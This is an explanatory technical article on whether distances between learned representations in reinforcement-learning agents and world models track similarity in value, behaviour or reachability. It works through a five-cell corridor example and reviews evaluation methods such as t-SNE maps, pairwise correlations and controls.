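# Do Distances in Learned Representations Reflect Similar Function or Value?

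## What does it mean for a distance to reflect function or value?

A neural network turns its input, such as an image, a sentence or a sensor reading, into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and computes everything else from that. The vector is the input's representation (papers also write "embedding" or "latent"), and the part of the network that computes it is the encoder. Vectors are points in a space, often with hundreds of dimensions, so any two are some distance apart. Researchers often treat that distance as a measure of similarity. For example, a robot's planning software may treat a predicted situation as nearly at the goal because their vectors are close together. Someone studying a game-playing agent may assume that two positions with nearby vectors are worth about the same.

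The definition of an encoder does not guarantee that distances between its representations reflect similarity in function or value. Whether they do can vary between networks, and distances within a single network may reflect one kind of similarity but not another.

Learned representations are appealing partly because distances between raw inputs are a poor measure of similarity in function or value. *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (2018) rejected pixel distance as a way to score a robot's progress, because two nearly identical arrangements of objects can produce very different images. In *Dynamics-Aware Embeddings*, Whitney, Agarwal and colleagues (2019) give the example of a dot on a line. Moving the dot by one unit changes the image exactly as much as moving it by a hundred, since either way one patch of pixels goes dark and another lights up. The distance between the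 dot's coordinates does reflect how far it moved. But learning a representation isn't enough to fix the problem, since the 2018 paper also found that distances in an ordinary autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and rebuild it, often failed to produce meaningful behaviour.

### Two ways to measure distance

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths, which makes it a common choice for comparing representations, as in *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (2026). It ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite directions).

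Euclidean distance and cosine similarity can give different nearest neighbours. For example, the vector (1, 0) is closer to (0, 1) than to (10, 0) by Euclidean distance (about 1.4 versus 9), but it is more similar to (10, 0) by cosine similarity (1 versus 0). If an encoder scales every vector to length 1, both measures rank pairs identically.

Cosine distance is usually 1 minus cosine similarity, so 0 means that two vectors point in the same direction. However, the table of distances in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) gives the formula for cosine similarity under the name "cosine distance", so a value of 1 there means "same direction" rather than "far apart".

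### Value, and a corridor with five cells

"Value" has a technical meaning that comes from reinforcement learning, the training of an agent by reward. At each moment the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, the environment pays a reward (often zero) and moves to a new state. The standard formal model of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. A policy is a rule for picking actions. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so that a reward two steps further off shrinks by γ². The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of all discounted rewards from there on:

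V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

"Value" without a named policy usually means value under the best policy. The action-value Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy.

Now take a corridor with cells numbered 1 to 5. The agent moves left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. Entering cell 3 pays 1 and ends the episode; nothing else pays. The discount is 0.9. From cell 2 or cell 4 the agent can collect the reward at once, so both are worth 1. From cell 1 or cell 5 it needs one step more, so both are worth 0.9. (Cell 3 can stay out of the comparison, since the agent never acts there.)

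Suppose an encoder represents each cell by its position. Cells 2 and 4 are then two units apart although their values are equal, and cells 1 and 5, which also have equal values, are as far apart as the corridor allows. If the encoder instead represents each cell by its value, the distance between any two cells equals their difference in value, so cells 2 and 4 have the same representation. But the best action is to go right in cell 2 and left in cell 4, and a fixed rule that picks actions from this representation alone must pick the same action in both. If it picks "right", an agent that starts in cell 4 never reaches the reward, whatever it does in cell 5.

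So the two encoders are good for different things. The one with perfect value distances is useless for choosing actions, while the one that supports perfect action has distances that are often misleading about value.

### "Near implies similar" and "similar implies near"

People often run together two claims about a representation. One is that nearby vectors have similar values: near implies similar. The other is that states with similar values have nearby vectors: similar implies near. With φ for the encoder and K and L for fixed constants, a strong version of each looks like this:

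near implies similar: |V(s) − V(t)| ≤ K · ‖φ(s) − φ(t)‖

similar implies near: ‖φ(s) − φ(t)‖ ≤ L · |V(s) − V(t)|

The corridor with the position encoder satisfies "near implies similar" with K = 0.1, because one step never changes the value by more than 0.1. It violates "similar implies near" for every L, because cells 1 and 5 have the same value but are four units apart.

Guessing the value of an unfamiliar state from the states around it relies on the claim that "near implies similar". This claim supports no conclusion about vectors that are far apart. Someone who sees two distant vectors and concludes that the network has found an important difference between the inputs is relying on "similar implies near", which may well be false even where "near implies similar" holds.

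A distance can trivially satisfy either the requirement that nearby states have similar value or the requirement that states of similar value be nearby. Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro (2021), in *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning*, illustrate this with a five-state MDP under three notions of distance. The first puts every state far from every other. Nearby states then never differ in value, but only because no state has neighbours, so nothing the agent learns about one state carries over to another. The second puts all five states at distance zero, which brings states of equal value together but no longer separates good states from bad ones. The useful notion in their example falls between these two and groups states by their long-term behaviour.

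Many researchers want both claims to hold. Echchahed and Castro ask that points close in the latent space yield similar value predictions, and they describe a family of methods that map functionally equivalent observations to similar points. In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) combine part of each claim in their definition of "perfect denoising". Two observations that differ only in irrelevant noise, such as a changing video behind a simulated robot, must get the same representation, and two that differ in the task-relevant state must get different ones. The definition specifies only whether a distance is zero, not how far apart different states should be.

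### How strong is the match?

A latent distance is the distance between two representations, and it is supposed to track a target distance, which is a difference in value, behaviour or outcome. The two distances can agree more or less strictly.

The weakest useful form of agreement holds only among close neighbours. In *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*, You, Tao and colleagues (2026) examined a network that plans for a dot moving between two rooms through a doorway. For one goal, they compared latent distance with the length of the shortest walkable path. Within 12 pixels of the goal, the two measures ranked positions almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. Over the whole arena the correlation was −0.17, so checking only positions near the goal would have been misleading.

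A stronger match is correct rank order everywhere, meaning that whenever one pair of states is more alike than another pair, its vectors are closer. This is enough for many planners. The planner that You and colleagues studied generates candidate action sequences and ranks them by the squared Euclidean distance between the predicted end state and the goal. Squaring the distance does no harm because it doesn't change the ranking. However, we can't tell from rank order alone how much worse one option is than another.

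This requires latent distance to be proportional to target distance for all pairs. Luo and colleagues use the special case in which the two are equal, an isometric embedding, as the common aim behind five methods for training encoders. The corridor's value encoder is an isometric embedding. Real encoders trained on images can only approximate one, so it is reasonable to ask for bounds instead. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) states an assumption called local bounded distortion, under which latent distance lies between a smaller and a larger constant multiple of task distance for the pairs a planner encounters. The lower bound gives "near implies similar" and the upper bound gives "similar implies near".

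Bounded distortion is weaker than proportionality and does not guarantee that latent distances rank pairs in the same order as task distances. If the constants are 0.5 and 2, a pair with task distance 1 can have latent distance 2 while a pair with task distance 3 has latent distance 1.5, which reverses their order. These constants guarantee the correct order only when one task distance is more than four times the other. It therefore matters how close together the constants are, as well as whether they exist.

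### Similar in what respect?

All of this leaves open what the target is. Four kinds recur, and they disagree more often than one might expect.

Value is the simplest, a single number per state. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls two states value equivalent under a policy if they have the same value under it. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that a representation built to predict value implicitly depends on the policy whose value it predicts. States can therefore be equivalent under one policy but not another. In the corridor, cells 2 and 4 have equal value under the best policy. Under "always go right", cell 2 is still worth 1, but cell 4 is worth 0 because the agent walks to the end wall and stays there.

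A stricter target compares both the reward each action gives and the dynamics, meaning the states each action leads to. Two states that match on both for every action are bisimilar, and a bisimulation metric gives a graded distance based on how closely states match. Whitney and colleagues use dynamics without rewards, placing states together if the same actions lead them to similar outcomes. They note that if two states have identical successors, their values can differ by no more than the range of a single reward. If the successors are only similar, the values can in general differ by any amount, though Whitney and colleagues suggest that this will not happen in many tasks of interest.

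Reachability is the number of steps needed to get from one state to another, including any detours around obstacles. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) uses the same two-room layout to show how reachability differs from closeness in space, since two points on either side of the wall may be a long detour apart. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) argues that a planner's objective has to capture reachability rather than proximity. Reachability can also differ by direction. For example, dropping off a ledge takes one step, but climbing back may take twenty. Euclidean distance is the same in both directions, so it can never match such a target exactly.

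The remaining target is the model's own output, such as an agent's choice of action or the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next words. Distance reflects this target if two inputs with nearby representations make the network produce nearly the same output, regardless of what the outside world is like.

Similarity in function or value is different from similarity in appearance or meaning. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, distinguishes grouping states by meaning or appearance from grouping them by what an agent can do from them. An agent may have very different actions available in two scenes that look almost the same, while scenes that look nothing alike may be equivalent for the task.

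The corridor is small enough to compute most of the targets by hand. The action-value column below uses one of the distances from Le Lan and colleagues, the largest difference between two states in the value of any one action. In cell 2, going right is worth 1 and going left is worth 0.81. These values are swapped in cell 4, so the distance between the two cells is 0.19.

| Cells | Distance by position | Difference in value | Largest gap in action-value | Best actions | Steps from one to the other |
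|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | same | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.19 | opposite | no route |
| 1 and 5 | 4 | 0 | 0.09 | opposite | no route |
| 2 and 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.19 | opposite | no route |

Cells 2 and 4 have the same value, but no pair of cells is further apart in action-value. An agent also cannot move between them, because the only path goes through cell 3, where the episode ends.

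Long before deep networks, researchers faced this problem when deciding which states a program could safely merge. In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman list five senses in which two states may count as the same: same one-step rewards and dynamics, same action-values under every policy, same optimal action-values, same best action with the same value, and same best action only. Planning over the merged states still finds an optimal policy under the first four senses but can fail under the last. The list does not include equal value alone, which is the sense in which cells 2 and 4 are the same.

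Merging states that share a best action can erase differences in their value. *Decision-Centered Abstractions via Orthogonal Estimation of Difference-of-Q Functions* (2024) gives an example in which two actions are worth 100 and 101 in one state, and 0 and 1 in another. The same action is better in both states, by the same margin, so the states are interchangeable for an agent already in one of them. But an agent one step earlier, choosing which state to enter, needs to know that the first is worth 100 more, and a representation that puts them at distance zero has lost that information. Whether the two states are similar depends on whether similarity is measured by the choice of action or by value.

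## How is latent distance checked against value or behaviour?

To check whether an agent's representation puts states of similar value near each other, a researcher encodes a sample of states, determines each state's value, and compares the distances between the vectors with the differences in value. Different methods of comparison can give opposite answers for the same network. Some depend only on close neighbours, while others depend mostly on pairs that are far apart.

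The result also depends on which states are compared. In *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022) kept 1,000 transitions from a random policy to cover the whole environment. A well-trained agent heads straight for the reward, so recordings of it would contain few bad states to compare with the good ones. In the two-room world, You and colleagues avoided this problem by placing the dot at each of the 1,882 permitted points on a fine grid.

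### Plots coloured by value

The most common check is visual. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, studied deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate the value of each action in an Atari game from the screen. For each of 120,000 game states, they recorded the 512 activations of the network's last hidden layer. They reduced these to 50 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance, and then used t-SNE to place every state on a two-dimensional map. They coloured the points by the network's value estimates or by hand-made features such as the player's position. A patch of a single colour on the value map suggests that the network groups states of similar value.

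The trouble is that t-SNE doesn't try to preserve distances. For each point i, it turns the distances d to all other points into affinities that sum to 1:

p(j | i) = exp(−d(i,j)² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d(i,k)² / 2σᵢ²)

The algorithm chooses the width σᵢ separately for each point so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. The user sets this number, called the perplexity. The algorithm then moves the points until their affinities on the map, which it computes with a different formula, match the original ones as closely as it can.

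*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the possible t-SNE maps unchanged. The constant multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator in t-SNE's similarity formula by the same factor, which cancels. But a large enough constant makes all the distances nearly equal, so a map with well-separated clusters can come from data whose clusters are barely separated. Conversely, Bergam and colleagues produced very different maps from sets of 200 points whose squared distances differed by about 1%. They also prove that t-SNE cannot draw one point as extremely far from all the others. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (Li and Mossel, 2026) shows that if all points are equally far apart, the best solution places them all on the same spot.

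In the two-room world, judging the latent space by its t-SNE map would have been misleading. You et al. flattened the same vectors in several ways and compared distances on each map with distances in the rooms. The t-SNE map recovered the layout well, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Metric multidimensional scaling, which tries to preserve Euclidean distances, folded the rooms onto each other and reached only 0.32. The planner used Euclidean distance, so the multidimensional scaling map better reflected the distances it relied on, even though it matched the rooms less well.

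### Values among nearest neighbours

Another check uses neighbourhoods in the full latent space instead of the map. For each state, it averages the absolute difference in value between that state and its k nearest neighbours (say, ten). This average is then divided by the average difference between randomly chosen pairs. A result near 0 means that neighbours have very similar values, and a result near 1 means that their values are no more alike than those of random pairs.

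Whitney and colleagues came close to this check. They gathered 10,000 states from a random policy on a simulated reaching task and coloured each by its value under a near-optimal policy. They made t-SNE maps of three representations: their learned embedding, the raw pixels, and a short list of joint angles, positions and velocities. They judged by eye that nearby states had the most similar values in the map of the learned embedding. However, t-SNE distorts distances, and the ratio above would have given a numerical comparison. *Learning low-dimensional state embeddings and metastable clusters from time series data* (2019) instead shows selected pairs of game screens that look different but are close together in the embedding and have similar predicted values.

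The examples in *Learning low-dimensional state embeddings and metastable clusters from time series data* show that such pairs exist, but not how common they are.

In the corridor from earlier, with position as the representation, neighbours are less alike in value than random pairs. Each cell's nearest neighbour differs from it in value by 0.1, while the average gap over all six pairs of non-goal cells is 0.067, a ratio of 1.5. This odd result arises because the corridor is so short that one step covers the whole range of values. In a corridor of 101 cells with the reward in the middle and the same discount, neighbours differ by about 0.02 on average and random pairs by about 0.25, a ratio of 0.08.

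In recorded episodes, the nearest neighbour of a frame is often the next frame of the same episode, and its value is similar simply because almost no time has passed. Leaving out neighbours from the same episode makes the check harder and more informative.

### Correlation over pairs

The neighbour check doesn't cover pairs that are far apart. A correlation over all pairs does. Write dᵢⱼ for the latent distance between states i and j, tᵢⱼ for their target distance, and d̄ and t̄ for the two averages. The Pearson correlation is

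r = Σ (dᵢⱼ − d̄)(tᵢⱼ − t̄) / √( Σ (dᵢⱼ − d̄)² · Σ (tᵢⱼ − t̄)² )

where each sum runs over all pairs. It is 1 if the points (dᵢⱼ, tᵢⱼ) lie on a rising straight line, and near 0 if there is no linear trend. Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so it is 1 whenever a larger latent distance always goes with a larger target distance, along a line or a curve.

Albers, Suau and Oliehoek (2021), in *Using Bisimulation Metrics to Analyze and Evaluate Latent State Representations*, computed Pearson correlations between a DQN's latent distances in a small grid world and three targets: a bisimulation metric, the largest gap in immediate reward over all actions, and the largest gap in optimal action-value. Comparing these correlations for the same latent vectors helps to show which kind of similarity the distances follow.

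The corridor is small enough to do by hand. Each pair of non-goal cells has a distance in position and a gap in value:

| Cells | Distance | Value gap | Gap divided by distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.100 |
| 4 and 5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.100 |
| 2 and 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 4 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.033 |
| 2 and 5 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.033 |
| 1 and 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The Pearson and Spearman correlations are both about −0.43. Yet value equals 1.1 − 0.1 × |position − 3|, so a probe that can compute an absolute value would recover it perfectly from position. A low correlation is therefore not evidence that a network lacks information about value.

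Neighbours can have similar values even when the correlation over all pairs is weak. In the 101-cell corridor, neighbours are about twelve times as alike as random pairs, but the Pearson correlation is only −0.07 because cells of equal value on opposite sides of the reward can be up to 100 steps apart. A correlation can be low because nearby states have different values or because states with similar values are far apart, and we can't tell which from the coefficient alone.

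### Correlation within distance bands

Splitting pairs into bands by true distance can show where a correlation comes from. Singh did this for 7,140 pairs of positions in the two-room world, and reported the number of pairs and mean latent distance in each band, along with the correlation within most bands. Only 648 of the pairs, about 9%, were less than 20 units apart. Most random pairs are far apart in most environments, so researchers can learn little about close neighbours from an overall correlation and have to examine them separately. In Singh's data, latent distances were informative at short range and nearly uninformative beyond it.

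If the mean latent distance keeps rising from band to band, the representation separates near pairs from far ones. The correlation inside a band measures whether the representation also orders pairs whose true distances are already similar, which is harder. Narrowing the range of one variable tends to lower a correlation even when the underlying relationship hasn't changed. A weak correlation in a narrow band is therefore not alarming by itself, and it is less worrying than band means that stay flat or fall.

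You et al. plotted the median and the 10th and 90th percentiles of each band, and dropped bands with fewer than 1,000 pairs. The percentiles matter because two bands can have different medians and still overlap almost completely.

Both studies grouped pairs of states by true distance, which shows how far apart the vectors are for states a known distance apart. Testing whether nearby vectors represent similar states requires grouping the pairs by latent distance instead and looking at the spread of true distances or values in each group.

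Banding can also hold one kind of similarity fixed while testing another. Singh matched pairs on straight-line distance, then compared pairs in the same room with pairs on opposite sides of a wall. A cost that reflects reachability should be higher for the pairs separated by the wall.

### Ratios of value gap to distance

Wang and colleagues defined several properties of a representation, and three of them use distances directly. Let vᵢⱼ be the absolute difference in value between two states. Their measure of complexity reduction starts from the average ratio over all pairs:

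L_rep = average of vᵢⱼ / dᵢⱼ

complexity reduction = 1 − L_rep / L_max

where L_max is the largest L_rep of any representation in their study at any point in training. A small ratio means that value changes slowly as one moves through the latent space, which leaves an easier function for the rest of the network to learn.

The largest ratio of value difference to latent distance over all pairs would estimate the Lipschitz constant, which bounds how fast value can change. Wang and colleagues tried this maximum but preferred the average, because one place where value changes sharply can give two very different representations the same maximum. They also found that the average correlated better with how quickly an agent could learn a new task using the frozen representation. However, a low average does not rule out a large ratio for a particular pair. With 1,000 states there are 499,500 pairs,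 so a single pair with a ratio of 100 raises the average by only about 0.0002.

In the corridor, the average ratio is 0.044 and the largest is 0.1. Multiplying the position by ten leaves every comparison between pairs unchanged but divides both numbers by ten. The encoder that represents each cell by its value has a ratio of 1 wherever the ratio is defined, so it scores far worse than position on this measure, although its distances match value perfectly.

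| Representation | Correlation | Average ratio | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | −0.43 | 0.044 | 0.50 |
| Position × 10 | −0.43 | 0.0044 | 0.50 |
| Value | 1 | 1 (leaving out two pairs at distance zero) | 0.50 |

Dividing by L_max does not solve this problem, because every representation in the study shares the same L_max. It also makes the score depend on the worst network in the comparison, so a complexity reduction of 0.8 in one study may not be equivalent to 0.8 in another.

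Diversity, the last column, does correct for scale:

diversity = 1 − average of min( (vᵢⱼ / v_max) / (dᵢⱼ / d_max + 0.01), 1 )

Here v_max and d_max are the largest value gap and the largest latent distance, and the average runs over all N² ordered pairs, including each state paired with itself. The measure is meant to detect specialisation. If a representation keeps states with similar values apart, the ratio is small and diversity is high. If it separates states only by their value, the ratio is close to 1 and diversity is low. High diversity is therefore partly the opposite of alignment between latent distance and value. Wang and colleagues wanted high diversity because a representation built for one value function may be a poor basis for learning another.

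In the corridor, the formula scores the position and value encoders equally, at 0.50, even though the value encoder is as specialised as an encoder can be. This happens because pairs with exactly equal values contribute zero whatever their distance, and half of the corridor's 16 pairs have equal values. A network's value estimates are rarely exactly equal, so this should matter less in practice. A single outlier is a more likely problem, because it can set d_max for all the other pairs.

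Dynamics awareness leaves value out altogether. It compares the distance from each state to its successor with the distance to a random state from the sample:

dynamics awareness = (mean distance to random state − mean distance to successor) / mean distance to random state

The result is 1 if successors have the same representation as the states before them, 0 if they are no closer than random states, and negative if they are further away. The corridor scores 0.57 when position is the representation, actions are random, and the four non-goal cells are visited equally often. So this encoder places successive states reasonably close together, even though its correlation with value is negative.

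Other papers remove scale differently, for other purposes. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) compares encoders of different widths by dividing Euclidean distance by √(2D), where D is the number of entries in each vector. If the entries of two vectors are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, their squared distance averages 2D, so a score of about 1 means the vectors are as far apart as two unrelated ones. In *VIScore* (2026), Wu, Balestriero and Levine divide the latent distance that corresponds to the task's margin for success by the typical error of the model's predictions. Rescaling the latent space multiplies both by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change.

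### Agreement in ranking candidate actions

A planner compares possible outcomes with one goal rather than comparing all pairs of states, so a representation can be good for planning even if its pairwise correlation is poor. If cell 3 is the goal in the corridor, cells 2 and 4 are one unit away and worth 1, and cells 1 and 5 are two units away and worth 0.9. Ordering these cells by distance from the goal also orders them by value, even though the pairwise correlation is −0.43.

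The corresponding check starts from one state and one goal. The researcher samples a set of action sequences, runs each in the simulator and ranks the outcomes twice: by latent distance to the goal, and by true distance or by value. Kendall's tau measures how well the two rankings agree:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Without ties, Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. A τ of 0.6 then means that the two rankings put 80% of pairs in the same order. A common variant corrects for ties and gives the corridor a τ of 1.

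In *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026) ranked candidate action sequences by the latent distance from the predicted end state to the goal. They then ran the same sequences in the simulator, encoded the real end states, and ranked those by latent distance to the goal. They compared the two rankings using τ, which measures whether prediction errors change the order. Because both rankings use latent distance, τ could be 1 even if latent distance had nothing to do with the task, and Hu and colleagues say it doesn't measure agreement with task distance. To measure that agreement, they used a separate Spearman correlation between latent distance and differences in task state, such as the position and angle of an object.

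Kendall's tau also gives a swap between two poor candidates the same weight as a swap between the two best. In the search that You and colleagues studied, the planner sampled 300 sequences at a time and kept the 30 with the lowest cost, so ranking mistakes near the top mattered far more. It helps to also report how much further from the goal the top-ranked candidate ends up than the best available candidate.

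Ranking real end states well by latent distance doesn't guarantee good plans, because the planner scores predicted states and searches for the one with the best score. Wu and colleagues tested diagnostics by correlating them with planning success across many trained models. Their own score, which also covers the predictor and the planner, correlated more strongly with success than measures of the encoded states alone.

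### Controls

These numbers mean little without a baseline, and the obvious one is the raw input. Albers and colleagues gave their agent observations that included one irrelevant feature, represented in three different ways. For the raw observations, the correlation between input distance and the bisimulation metric was 0.251, 0.087 or 0.015, depending on the representation. A correlation of 0.25 after training would therefore be a large improvement for the third representation but no improvement for the first.

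An untrained network with the same architecture is a different baseline, useful because only the difference between the trained and untrained networks can count as learned. Untrained networks can do surprisingly well, since similar inputs tend to give similar outputs even when the weights are random, and successive frames of a game are usually similar. Wang and colleagues found relatively high dynamics awareness in untrained networks on two of three Atari games. Albers and colleagues saw a neat cluster for each value of the irrelevant feature in a t-SNE plot made before training.

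To find out what chance alone would produce, a researcher can keep the vectors fixed, shuffle the values among the states and recompute the score, perhaps a thousand times. The shuffle has to move values between states, because shuffling the list of pairwise gaps would create combinations that no set of values could produce, such as A equal to B and B equal to C while A differs from C. In the corridor, four cells can be split into two pairs of equal value in only three distinct ways. One split gives a correlation of 0.85, and the other two give −0.43, the same as the corridor's actual result. Four cells are far too few to conclude anything about how such encoders behave in general.

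The same dependence between pairs affects error bars. The banded test has 7,140 pairs, which is the number that 120 states would produce. Each state would then appear in 119 pairs, so one badly encoded state would distort all of them. A standard significance test treats the pairs as independent, which makes the result look much more certain than it is. It is better to resample whole states, recompute the score each time and drop any pair made of two copies of one state. If many states come from the same episode, it is safer to resample whole episodes. You and colleagues did this for planning success wherever a group could hold several start–goal pairs from one episode.

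The check should also use states the network wasn't trained on. A network may have memorised its training states, and the distances between them may then be a poor guide to distances between new states. Hu and colleagues computed their correlations on held-out frames. Holding out random frames isn't enough when the frames just before and after them remain in the training set, so the test set should consist of whole episodes.

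The last control concerns where the values come from. Wang and colleagues used the network's highest action-value estimate as the value of a state, and Zahavy and colleagues used the network's estimates to colour their maps. This makes the test circular, because the value estimates in a standard DQN are weighted sums of the last hidden layer's activations. Two states with nearly the same activations must therefore get nearly the same estimates, even if those estimates are badly wrong. If the network overestimated a losing position, the map would show it among winning positions in the same colour and look just as orderly. The network's estimates are a proper target only when the question is what the network will output.

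True values take more work to obtain. In a small environment, a researcher can compute them exactly, as Albers and colleagues could for the optimal action-values of their grid world. In a larger one, a researcher can estimate them by restarting the simulator from each state, running a fixed policy many times and averaging the discounted rewards. The policy must be the same for every state. Too few runs leave noise in the averages, which tends to pull correlations towards zero and makes states of equal value look different.

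## Do agents trained to predict value place states of equal value together?

Agents trained to predict value place states of equal value together only in part. A network must represent states differently if their predicted values differ, but it can predict value accurately without placing states of equal value close together. A standard DQN computes its action-value estimates as weighted sums of its last hidden layer. If that layer has 512 units and the game has six actions, two vectors can differ in at least 506 independent directions without changing any of the six estimates. The training loss depends only on the estimates, so it does not penalise distance in those directions. If states of equal value do end up close together, something else must be the cause, such as a shortage of units, the way gradient descent changes the weights, or similarities already present in the input.

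A DQN also estimates a value for each action rather than one value per state. Cells 2 and 4 of the corridor have the same value but opposite best actions, so a DQN would make mistakes if it gave them the same vector. At most, we can expect it to group states whose action-values all match.

### Early maps of Atari agents

The oldest evidence comes from t-SNE maps that Zahavy and colleagues made in 2016. States with similar estimated values often form patches on these maps, but other features also separate the states. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the agent digs a tunnel on the left and then keeps the ball above the bricks. The estimates rise as the tunnel nears completion, but within each stage, the states form separate clusters according to the ball's position and direction. Screens in which an emulator bug let the ball through an unfinished tunnel also form their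 own cluster, even though the network gives them high estimates like those of the other tunnel states.

The map of Seaquest has a clearer exception. The player steers a submarine that rescues divers, and the map separates states with a diver on board from states without one, even though having a diver does not raise the value estimates. In Pacman, the states in a cluster share a pattern of remaining bricks, a player location and a similar value. Bricks only disappear during a game, so the number remaining also tracks time, and we can't tell from the map whether states are grouped by value, progress or elapsed time.

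*Learning low-dimensional state embeddings and metastable clusters from time series data* (2019) examined 47,936 states from 130 games of Demon Attack. On a t-SNE map of the DQN's last hidden layer, nearby states tended to have similar predicted values. But the three pairs of screens that the paper picks out for their similar values were far apart on that map. In one pair, both screens show a laser about to destroy a demon. These pairs came together only in a second embedding, computed from the hidden-layer vectors based on which states tend to follow which. This hints that in the DQN's own layer, closeness predicted similar value better than similar value predicted closeness.

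An encoder can group states by value without being trained on value, at least in a task like the one Whitney and colleagues used. The encoder behind the most orderly of their three maps learned without rewards. It was trained only to compress each image while predicting the state that would follow a short sequence of random actions. Finding that neighbours have similar values therefore does not prove that value training put them together.

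### A gridworld with three phases of training

Albers and colleagues correlated latent distance with their three targets in a 3×3 grid world where the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the centre. A state consists of the agent's square and heading, and the agent can move forward or rotate. The irrelevant feature in each observation takes one of five values at random.

The grid is also symmetric under quarter turns. Actions are relative to the agent's heading, so rotating the whole grid this way changes neither the rewards nor the effects of actions. Standing above the goal and facing down is therefore equivalent to standing left of the goal and facing right. A bisimulation metric, which compares the rewards and consequences of every action, puts these two states at distance zero.

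Equal value is a looser condition. Suppose "rotate" means a quarter turn clockwise. An agent above the goal and facing away from it needs three moves to reach the reward, and so does an agent in the top left corner facing right. The two states have the same value, but the agent should rotate in the first and move forward in the second.

Albers and colleagues trained a small DQN with 50 hidden units. During training, a DQN adjusts its estimate for an action towards the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. It takes that next value from an older copy of itself, the target network, which Albers and colleagues refreshed every 50 episodes. Each refresh lets information about the reward travel back by one more step. As training went on, they tracked the three correlations and found three overlapping phases:

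| Phase | What the vectors group by | What the correlations do |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Reward within the next few steps | The match with immediate reward peaks, then drops after the first refresh |
| Middle | Increasingly, rewards and consequences of all actions | The match with the bisimulation metric rises, but never reaches 1 |
| Late | Optimal action-values | The match with action-value climbs in steps to nearly 1, while the match with the bisimulation metric falls |

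Before the first refresh, only the states one move from the reward formed a distinct cluster. After it, the states two moves away formed a second one. In the late phase, which began near episode 200, the correlation with action-value approached 1 as the agent settled on the optimal policy.

This is much stronger evidence than a map coloured by the network's own estimates, because the target here is the true optimal action-values. The inputs can't explain the result, because Albers and colleagues gave each combination of square and heading its own input unit. Ignoring the irrelevant feature, any two different combinations were equally far apart in the input, so the network had to learn which ones belong together, including those that are equivalent by symmetry. But it grouped them by action-value rather than by state value, so the two states that are three moves from the reward belong apart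 because their action-values differ, even though they have the same value.

The late fall in the bisimulation correlation occurs because matching action-values and matching the bisimulation metric require different distances between states. If latent distances in this grid matched action-values perfectly, pairs of states with the same best action would be 0.175 apart on average, and pairs with different best actions 0.333. If they matched the bisimulation metric instead, the averages would be 0.141 and 0.144. Arranging states by action-value therefore separates those with different best actions, which arranging them by bisimulation hardly does on average.

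How closely a network groups states by value depends partly on its size. Among networks large enough to learn the optimal policy, those with larger hidden layers matched action-value less closely at the end of training (a correlation of −0.199 between layer size and match) and the bisimulation metric more closely (0.272). Albers and colleagues explain that a small hidden layer has to group states by action-value for the output layer to produce the right estimates, while a large one has room to keep other distinctions. This fits the argument about unused directions, though both trends are weak.

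The scale of the irrelevant feature also affected the results. When its five values ran from 0 to 4 instead of 0 to 1, the feature dominated the distances between inputs, and large networks came less close to the bisimulation metric during training. With the 0-to-4 scale and only 10 hidden units, the final correlation with the metric was just 0.11. The three phases seem less sensitive to the setup, since Albers and colleagues report comparable learning processes on a 5×5 grid, a frozen-lake task and a corridor task in which the agent cannot observe its full state.

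### Tests on new inputs and new dynamics

Latent distances in a DQN end up closer to differences in action-values than to the bisimulation metric. To test whether this matters, Albers and colleagues trained some networks with an extra loss that pulled latent distances towards the metric. In the 10-unit network, this raised the final correlation between latent distances and the metric from 0.11 to 0.98.

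Albers and colleagues first tested the networks on unfamiliar values of the irrelevant feature, drawn from ranges up to 1,000 times as wide as in training, and counted how often the network still chose the best action. The extra loss helped when the range was moderately wider, because it made the network ignore the feature more completely, but it hurt when the range was extremely wide. Even networks trained with the extra loss did not ignore the feature entirely, so a huge value could still move a state's vector far. A shift of a given size is more likely to change the chosen action when states with different best actions are close together, as they are under the bisimulation metric. The extra loss also helped less in larger networks, which had 65 hidden units. It was faded out before training ended, and these networks then began to respond to the irrelevant feature again.

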